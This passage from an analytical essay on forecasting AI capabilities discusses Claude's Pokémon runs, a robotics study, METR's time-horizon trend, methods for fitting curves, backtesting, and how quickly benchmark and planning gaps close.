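| Aid | Expected result if Opus 4.6 can't see the switches | Expected result if it sees them but dismisses them |
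|---|---|---|
| None | Stuck | Stuck |
| A text description of how each tile looks, without saying what it is | Much faster | Little change |
| Advice to find the tile that looks different before pushing | Little change | Much faster |
| Both | Much faster | Much faster |

If only the combination helped, both weaknesses would have been holding the model back.

### A second case, with robots

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran this kind of test on a larger scale in *Claude plays robotics*. They had Claude and other models control mostly simulated robots through several interfaces. A model could set the motor forces itself, write a control program, train a controller, or give instructions to an already trained controller. The overall score rose from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, with the most consistent gains where the model gave high-level instructions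 and the least consistent where it controlled the motors.

Models that controlled the robot arm directly succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Every model did far better when it supervised a trained controller, but on the standard tasks the controller did even better without a supervisor. A forecaster who looked at only one interface could conclude that the models were hopeless or nearly ready, depending on which one.

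Berman and colleagues then gave the models perceptual aids one at a time. For the arm, a cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point raised Mythos Preview's success from 6% to 32%. With 50 trials per condition, the gain is unlikely to be luck. Depth maps and object outlines made little difference, although they seem to contain the right kind of information. For a walking robot, a compass reading helped every model configuration tested. The researchers concluded that the models mainly needed better orientation and benefited less from more views of the scene.

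The effect of an aid also changed from one release to the next, so a diagnosis of one release may not apply to a later one. Replacing the robot's forward camera with a view from behind lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. So judging spatial layout from images was a serious weakness of the older models and a smaller one by Opus 4.6. This slightly supports the viewer who thought Opus 4.6 could see the switches, but a robot's camera image is very different from pixel art.

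The study also found a plateau with a different cause. The average score on eleven navigation tasks barely changed from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, which Berman and colleagues call "an artifact of averaging". Compared with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 gained 24 points on correcting an incomplete turn and 11 on finding its way back, but fell from 15% to 3% on getting around invisible walls. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and no single obstacle blocked progress. A forecaster who sees a flat average should check the separate tasks before looking for a bottleneck.

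On simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, most newer models hardly beat older ones on the first attempt but pulled ahead on later attempts, after seeing what had gone wrong. People who watched models play Pokémon similarly said that newer releases broke out of loops faster.

One navigation task removes the camera to rule out poor vision as a cause of failure. The model gets a map of a course and must submit all its movement commands in advance. On a short L-shaped hallway, every model improved with practice, and Mythos Preview did well after one example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models learn a particular sequence and are "not yet general planners".

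That may be too strong, because the model can't correct its course along the way. Small errors in judging how far a command moves the robot add up, so a good plan could still miss the goal. The task separates planning from vision but not from accurate execution.

### Has the planning gap closed?

Some of the failures that people blamed on planning in March 2025 have disappeared. Bradshaw's friend had complained that 3.7 Sonnet couldn't change its goal when its team was in trouble. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Fable 5 changed its goal after the first gym. When its main Pokémon ran low on moves, it rewrote its notes to avoid all battles and head for the next Pokémon Center. Opus 4.7 won the game without an obvious new paradigm. After narrowly losing its first battle with the Champion, it bought healing items and revives, and used one in the battle that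 won the game.

But finishing the game is imperfect evidence of planning, because a model that can recall the plot doesn't have to work out the next goal. Fable 5's early note about Oak's Parcel showed this kind of recall.

An agent can also make up for poor planning by playing for a long time. Opus 4.5 seemed to find the key in the Cinnabar mansion almost by accident, after 112,000 steps. Bradshaw at first suggested in his post that random button presses could finish the game, but he withdrew the claim after commenters showed that this would take an absurdly long time. A player needs some idea of where to go, but a rough one may be enough if the player has several months.

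Without the walkthroughs, Fable 5 could still plan over short stretches. In the fan-made game described in *The Brave Wanderer*, it lost a battle, wrote a plan for the rematch, trained, and won. But it wandered over longer stretches. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building it described as looking like a Pokémon Center, then walked on. More than a thousand turns later, a side quest required it to visit the town's Pokémon Center, but it went back to its starting base instead. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing in its notes where the building might be.

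Hu thinks the model's understanding, memory and strategy were all fine, and that it failed to turn pixels into a map. But in his own example, the model identified the building correctly when it saw it and then kept no useful record of it. That could just as well be a failure of memory, or of foresight about which places would matter later.

The planning gap has therefore narrowed a good deal on familiar games, but on an unfamiliar one Fable 5 still looked far less purposeful than a person would. Neither Hu nor Berman and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, so this may be out of date. Hu has ruled out adding a minimap because he wants to see what the model can do unaided, but someone else could run the same opening with one. Hu's diagnosis would look right if Fable 5 then moved through the fan-made game about as quickly as it moved through *FireRed*. If it still wandered with the minimap, poor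 planning would again be the most likely explanation.

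## Extending the curve

Once a forecaster has made the results comparable and found what holds the agent back, they can project the record forward. Before fitting a curve, they choose what to put on the horizontal axis, how to scale the vertical axis, and what shape the curve should take. Much of the forecast depends on these choices.

### The horizontal axis

By February 2025, four Claude releases had won 0, 0, 0 and 3 badges in *Pokémon Red*. A least-squares line fitted to those numbers by release date reaches eight badges in early 2027. A line fitted by release number reaches eight badges at the eleventh release in the record, which was Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The two dates differ because Anthropic began releasing models faster. Three releases followed the first within a year, and the next seven took just under fourteen months.

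A forecaster who used only the last two points would have expected eight badges by September 2025, or by the May 2025 release, the second after 3.7 Sonnet. The first model to win eight was Opus 4.5, the ninth release, released in November 2025.

Plotting progress by date is usually better than plotting it by release number, because the forecasting question has a deadline and a company can publish more or fewer versions without changing how fast its models improve. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is closer to the cause of progress, but companies rarely disclose it. When Epoch AI plots scores on its board-game benchmark against training compute, it can include only models with a published compute estimate.

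Another option is a capability index, which combines results from many tests into one number per model. It lets the forecaster estimate separately how fast models are improving and how much that improvement affects scores on the task. But a task can depend on something the index doesn't measure. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's board game jumped when it found a way to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's travel and fatigue. Earlier models had used the card without using its full power. Epoch has since banned the card.

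### The vertical scale

Raw scores are easy to read, but a rising straight line through them will eventually predict scores above the maximum. Log-odds avoid this because they have no upper limit. For a success rate *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 on this scale, while going from 90% to 98% adds 1.7, so gains near the maximum count for more. A straight line in log-odds is an S-curve in raw scores. The scale is undefined at 0% and 100%, so it can't be used for Claude's first three badge counts.

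Plotting times on a logarithmic scale makes equal ratios appear as equal distances. In the year from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the number of steps to the third badge halved about every nine months if measured from Anthropic's chart, or in less than six months if measured from the slower public run. Harness changes account for part of both trends, and neither trend can be used to predict when a model will finish the game.

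### Four points and their many S-curves

Suppose four releases, six months apart, score 2%, 4%, 8% and 15% on a benchmark. **These scores are invented.** An S-curve has the form

score = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the steepness and *t*₀ the inflection point, when growth stops accelerating and the score is half the ceiling. The table compares three S-curves with an exponential, all fitted to these four scores.

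| Curve | Next release | Release after that | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a 30% ceiling | 21% | 25% | Never |
| S-curve with a 60% ceiling | 25% | 36% | 22 months after the fourth release |
| S-curve with a 100% ceiling | 27% | 43% | 14 months after |
| Exponential | 30% | 59% | 11 months after |

Every curve passes within half a percentage point of all four scores. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, repeated runs of the same coding agent differed by at least 2.2 points, so we can't tell from the fit which curve is right. The next release might rule out the lowest ceiling, but the other three predictions are still close together. The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling another way, for example by checking how many of the benchmark's tasks are solvable.

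### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a scale with no maximum. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, which range from choosing the right file in a few seconds to projects of up to 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For tasks without usable attempts, researchers estimate it.
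2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt. The researchers convert the scores into successes and failures.
3. For each model, they fit a logistic curve to the chance of success at a task of length *t*: *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). The 50% horizon is *h*, and β shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. They plot the logarithm of *h* against release date and fit a straight line across the leading models. Its slope gives the doubling time.

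METR initially estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which simplifies the formula to *h*/(*h* + *t*). The model's chance of completing a four-hour task would then be 59/(59 + 240), or about 20%.

The horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

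METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated many of the models' time horizons. The doubling time now depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend line.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Changing the tasks can also change the trend. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

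The faster trend may not last. Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to act as agents could have given progress a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025, although they thought it was more likely to raise the growth rate. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

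### Where the measurements stop

METR is running out of long tasks for testing new models. In January 2026, it wrote that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours, it had timed people on only five. Its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said it was building new measurements because most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less.

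*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) refits the trend to project how coding agents will affect the software business. It follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. A forecaster can extend the line past 16 hours but can't yet check it there. The 26 human hours for *Pokémon Red* are above that limit.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

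That comparison favours the S-curve much less than it appears to. It measures errors in minutes, so the longest horizons dominate the total error. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-2's two seconds by a factor of ten adds almost nothing. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal percentage errors count equally. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they only want to show that a plateau is plausible.

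Later models provide a better test. METR's original estimates for models released around June 2025 were roughly 110 minutes. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so an inflection at that level would put the ceiling under four hours. By October 2026, some models had estimates above the 16-hour cutoff. Even if the exact values of those estimates are unreliable, they are far enough above the ceiling to show that the simple S-curve has failed.

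Ge and colleagues also offer a more elaborate forecast, in which an AI model's horizon is the product of its base ability and its gains from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. Each new technology can keep growth looking exponential for a while, so a plateau comes only when breakthroughs stop. This forecast agrees with METR's exponential until about July 2026 and falls below it afterwards. Where the two forecasts diverge, METR's measurements become too unreliable to show which is right.

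METR considered fitting an S-curve but decided against it. Kwa and colleagues argued that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and that with 12 leading models, extra parameters would probably overfit. They are right that the data can't locate a ceiling, but that is also a reason to keep some probability on a plateau, which a straight line on a log scale rules out.

### A constant chance of failure

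In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explains METR's results with a simpler curve. Suppose a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and the chance of failing is the same in every minute of human working time. This is a constant hazard rate, here for failure, and it gives

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

The horizon *h* then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

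For a model with a one-hour horizon, the two formulas give similar answers on short tasks and very different ones on long tasks. The logistic column uses an assumed β of 1.

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |
| 26 hours | 4% | About 1 in 67 million |

Ord's formula also converts a 50% horizon into horizons for higher success rates. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. If horizons double every four months, a model family should reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about six and a half months after it reaches 50%, and 99% about two years after.

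Ord judged by eye, without a formal comparison, that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. It fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which on his curve implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better than models at recovering from mistakes, or the average may mix strong and weak performers, which would also make the curve fall more slowly. Mixing easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on a model's curve.

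The main assumption fails in Pokémon because players can usually retry, so a 26-hour game is far easier than 26 hours of work in which every step has to succeed the first time.

### Criticisms of the time horizon

One objection is that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

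Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the curves predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 measures. But when they estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly after rescaling. METR's line may therefore still track steady progress, even where its units aren't quite minutes of human work. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn forecasters that difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest current tasks.

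Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. A program can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or limited resources. Each additional kind lowered success by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length predicted. Performance still improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks. This is a fairly good reply to the critics, but it covers only tasks that scored 8 or lower out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

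The human completion times are a weaker part of the forecast. On a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Kwa and colleagues reply that such errors matter little in a long extrapolation, because halving every horizon delays a forecast by only one doubling. The errors matter more for Pokémon, where the whole extrapolation covers 4.7 doublings and a fivefold error would shift it by 2.3 doublings.

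Extending the curve also works only if the error in estimated task times is the same at every length. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, horizons seemed to double about every 70 days, partly because annotators underestimated how long the easiest bugs would take. In a small check, tasks rated at about 4 minutes took METR's contractors about 33, while the estimates for longer tasks were close. These underestimates made the older models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

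### From date to index to score

A benchmark that reports only percentages needs another approach. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, split the forecast into two steps. The first predicts the general capability of the leading models from the date, using a straight line. The second predicts the benchmark score from that capability:

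capability = *c* × date + *d*

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(*e* × capability + *f*)))

The *e* in the exponent is a fitted constant, not the base of the exponential. The line is fitted only to models that led when they came out, but the S-curve is fitted to all available models. This gives the S-curve fit more data, and weaker models can still show how scores change with capability.

The study tried two measures of capability, Elo and PC-1. Elo is a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. The study tested six forecasting methods on 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks, always using older models to predict the performance of newer ones.

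| Capability measure | Typical error from date | Typical error from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None, straight to the score | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Elo | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| PC-1 | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Adding a step that predicts capability improved forecasts based on release date, but using Elo for that step made forecasts based on compute much worse. The agent forecasts used release date and Elo, although PC-1 had done slightly better, because Elo ratings were public for almost all the leading models.

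In February 2025, they forecast these scores for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best public harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 = human expert) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The best-harness forecast for SWE-bench Verified was a little high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the 87% forecast for January. That is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, as the method's typical error in the backtest was 9.5 points. The simple-harness forecast is harder to score because it assumed an agent that used no extra computation for reasoning, and leading models soon used it routinely. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this change could make their forecasts too low. Scoring the Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts fairly also requires results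 from comparable harnesses.

The forecasts depended as much on the harness as on the curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench tasks with the study's simple harness and 62% with the best public one. The forecast date for reaching 90% was March 2026 with the best harnesses and January 2028 with the simple one. For human-expert performance on RE-Bench, the central forecast was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

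This method would have been hard to use for Pokémon in early 2025. Its second step requires scores from several models on one harness, spread across much of the scale, but three of the four Claude releases had earned no badges.

### The horizon calculation for Pokémon

The time horizon, by contrast, gives a date from very little data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of about 60 minutes. A person takes about 26 hours to finish the game, so Claude needed log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 doublings to reach a horizon that long.

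| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR's trend since 2019 | October 2027 |
| 4 months | Middle of METR's early range for 2024 | September 2026 |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, on the new tasks | April 2026 |

Claude finished the game in May 2026, about a month after the earliest of these dates. This is weak evidence for the method, although it looks impressive.

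Forecasters in the spring of 2025 could not have used the 89-day figure, because METR published it in January 2026 and based it partly on models released after 3.7 Sonnet. The main trend available in that spring gave a date about a year and a half too late, and even the fast end of its interval, a doubling every 166 days, gives April 2027. METR had also mentioned a possible speed-up to one doubling every three to five months. That range rested on only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, but its middle would have given the best forecast available at the time.

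The inputs are uncertain too. METR's interval for 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which puts the forecast based on an 89-day doubling time between February and July 2026. If a person needs 9 hours 38 minutes, as Stash's players reported, the same forecast moves to December 2025.

METR measured its horizons on software tasks that models do through text, but Pokémon depends heavily on vision. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried its method on video understanding, how long a task took humans was a poor predictor of whether models succeeded.

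A game is also a long chain of short tasks, most of which the player can retry. If the hardest single stretch takes a person an hour, Claude arguably needed only a one-hour horizon, which it already had in February 2025. If the whole game counts as one task, Claude needed a 26-hour horizon. The two interpretations give dates more than a year apart, and the calculation doesn't settle which is right.

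Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about two hours. The same calculation would have predicted its win at about the same time as Claude's, because it doesn't account for Gemini's much stronger harness.

### Testing a method on held-out releases

A single match can't show that a method works, but a forecaster can test it on releases that the method hasn't seen. Pimpale and colleagues did this with an expanding window, and *The Customer Is the Builder* does something similar by fitting the horizon trend to earlier models and comparing it with later ones. The procedure is simple:

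1. Pick a past date and use only the results and trend estimates available by then.
2. Forecast the releases that followed, at about the same distance ahead as the real question.
3. Add the next release to the data, refit, and repeat.
4. Measure the errors on the scale used for the forecast, and compare them with a simple alternative such as "no change".

Here is a small version for METR's horizons, without the refitting. Each forecast starts from 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon and is compared with METR's January 2026 estimates. The last column gives the root-mean-square error in doublings, so an error of 1 means the forecast was typically off by a factor of two.

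| Forecast | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min | 1.8 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 71 min | 104 min | 150 min | 1.0 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 80 min | 153 min | 284 min | 0.5 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 89 min | 215 min | 503 min | 0.5 |
| METR's estimate | 121 min | 214 min | 320 min | |

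By this test, the long-run trend did better than assuming no change but was too slow for all three models. The 89-day and four-month trends did equally well, but only the four-month trend passed a real test, because METR had used later models to calculate the 89-day trend.

Forecasting in real time is harder than backtesting. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes forecasts for 2026 that a METR employee made when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after making the forecasts, the employee already considered the ones about software much too conservative.

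Held-out errors also show how wide an interval should be. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank among all the errors, including itself, the chance that it is larger than all *k* previous ones is 1/(*k* + 1). That chance is 25% after three tests, so the largest error so far gives roughly a 75% interval. A 90% interval requires nine tests. Errors from successive releases aren't independent, though. The four-month trend was too low all three times, which suggests that the interval should be wider or its centre earlier. The interval should also be wider for forecasts that extend further ahead than the tests did. Pimpale and colleagues had little evidence about longer forecasts because some of their test windows were only two months long.

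When METR published its new estimates at the end of January 2026, a forecaster could have restarted the Pokémon calculation from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. That model was released in November 2025, and the remaining 2.3 doublings, at four months each, would have taken until late August 2026. At distances of up to nine months, the four-month trend had been off by at most 0.6 doublings, or about ten weeks. Allowing for that error in either direction gives an interval from mid-June to early November, and the actual date, in May, falls just before it.

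The interval is too narrow because it covers only errors in estimating the trend. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from whether the tasks represent real work. Resampling the data can't measure either of these. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the models 10,000 times, but its bands also leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

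For Pokémon, the forecaster also has to judge how well software horizons carry over. Suppose the required horizon could differ from 26 hours by a factor of five in either direction, since five times is the smallest gap METR found between contractors and maintainers. This adds an error of 2.3 doublings. If that error is independent of the trend error, the two combine to √(0.6² + 2.3²), or about 2.4 doublings, which is nearly ten months either way. The forecast then becomes any time up to June 2027.

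## Base rates for how long a gap stays open

The last Pokémon interval ran to June 2027, mainly because nobody knows how well a trend in software tasks carries over to a game. A forecaster can make a second estimate without a trend by looking at how long similar gaps between AI and people have stayed open. The cases the forecaster considers similar are the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how soon, the gaps in those cases closed.

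The choice of reference class can determine the forecast. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took twenty years to get from below the level of children playing under a heavy handicap to above every human player, but only six months to get from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion. Go therefore suggests a wait of decades if the reference class is programs that play worse than children, but months if it is programs close to professional level.

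In March 2025, *Pokémon Red* fitted several reference classes: hard benchmarks, tests of planning, and tasks that children could do but machines couldn't, such as tidying a room.

### Hard benchmarks

The table tracks five benchmarks from launch. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic fields. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, the closest of the five to Pokémon, gives the player small, unfamiliar games without instructions. SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 software bugs. A plus sign marks a censored case, where the benchmark was still open at the date of the score.

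| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Later score | Months open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 80.9%, November 2025 | 18, then OpenAI rejected it |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 44.4%, February 2026 | 13+ |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 77.1%, February 2026 | 11+ |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 |
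| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7%, September 2026 | 5+ |

Only the gap on FrontierMath Tier 4 clearly closed. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. However, Epoch had corrected errors across FrontierMath and cut this tier from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last scores come from slightly different problem sets.

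How long the gap on ARC-AGI-3 stays open depends on the harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives Astra 62.7% on the standard harness it uses to compare models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. A forecaster has to decide in advance which harness to use when judging whether the gap has closed.

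SWE-bench Verified ended differently. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only three points above what Opus 4.5 had reached.

The evidence for the other two benchmarks ends in February, with the scores Google reported when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either gap may have closed since then, so both cases are censored in February.

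The five benchmarks were open for a combined 61 months. If only FrontierMath counts as closed, the exponential model from the section on lucky runs gives an average wait of 61 months. If SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 also count, the average falls to 20 months. Dropping every open case leaves only FrontierMath's 14 months, the number people tend to quote.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger sample of 60 text benchmarks but measures something slightly different. It calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close together to tell apart. Its index is e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is 1 when the models are tied and near 0 when they are well separated. It was at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

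That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the top five models score between 86% and 90% on a 2,500-question test. The index is 0.68 with the square root, just short of high saturation, but practically zero with the real number of questions. In their own check, using the real number barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

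The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can look saturated even when every model is stuck at 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit it is often hard to tell from saturation. A forecaster needs to look at the scores as well as the index.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. If all benchmarks had the same constant hazard rate, at least 75% of the older group should have saturated. More likely, some benchmarks saturate quickly and others last for years. Developers may also stop reporting saturated tests, which would leave durable ones overrepresented among older benchmarks. Either way, a benchmark that has lasted three years without saturating is a poor comparison for a new one.

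The original ARC-AGI, published in 2019, was one of the durable benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues still listed it as unsaturated. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

### Planning tests

Bradshaw thought Claude's main weakness was planning, so planning tests are the most direct reference class for his diagnosis. The longest record comes from *PlanBench* (2022). In its main test, Blocksworld, a model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. A disguised version renames the objects and actions but keeps the same problem, to check whether the model is reasoning or recalling familiar wording.

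*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested successive models on 600 small problems with three to five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 much harder tasks, modelled on an international planning competition, including some that have hundreds of blocks and need over a thousand moves. It compared the models with classical planners, programs that search systematically for a plan.

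| Model | Year | Small problems | Small, disguised | Competition tasks | Competition, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | — | — | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 35% | 0.2% | — | — |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 63% | 0.8% | — | — |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 98% | 53% | — | — |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | — | — | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | — | — | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | — | — | 68% | 64% |
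| Best classical planner | — | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |

The gap on small problems in plain wording took 18 months to close, from GPT-4 to o1-preview. On the disguised version, no model before o1-preview had reached 5% with the standard prompts, so a trend line through the earlier scores would have stayed near zero. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised terms back, but o1-preview solved more than half. It still solved 37% when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, in case the old disguise had leaked into training data.

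They guessed that OpenAI had added reinforcement learning to steer the model's chain of reasoning. In March 2025, Bradshaw doubted that planning would improve without a new paradigm. On this test, the improvement did follow a new kind of training, but it took one release and had happened six months before he wrote.

The gap stayed open a little longer on problems that needed more moves. On 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only 24%. About a year later, GPT-5 solved 21 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks in the competition set, most of which need far more moves.

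Disguising the tasks now has little effect on the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 14 of the 245 disguised tasks that it could solve in plain wording. Its reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight kinds of task, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that earlier exposure may have helped it with those. But it failed seven tasks among the kinds it recognized and seven among the others, so recognition probably doesn't explain much of the result.

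Other models still depend on familiar words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi gradually renamed the terms in short Blocksworld problems, and a language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports work with open models such as Qwen3-32B. In that paper, direct planning by a language model solved none of the problems with misleading or meaningless names. The gap has closed only for the leading releases, which is enough to answer a forecasting question about "any model" but not one about a particular cheap model.

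One gap had already closed when a paper described it as open. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) left out Floortile, a task about robots painting floor tiles, on the grounds that no existing method achieved more than trivial performance on it. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the month before the paper appeared, solved 26 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Floortile tasks, while the best classical planner solved 21.

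Comparisons with classical planners depend on the choice of problems and the time limit. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, while the better of two classical planners solved 22 in one and 31 in the other. But the researchers picked problems that were hard for classical planners and stopped the planners after five minutes. Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes, and their planners did much better overall.

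Several kinds of planning remain open:

- **Box-pushing puzzles.** In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, much like the boulders in Victory Road. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks, compared with 22 for the best classical planner. In Rovers, which involves coordinating exploration vehicles, it solved 16, compared with 34.
- **Finding the shortest plan.** Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest plan for some problems with over 100 target blocks. When they put two target blocks in each tower, so that the model could not treat the towers separately, only 10% of its answers were optimal.
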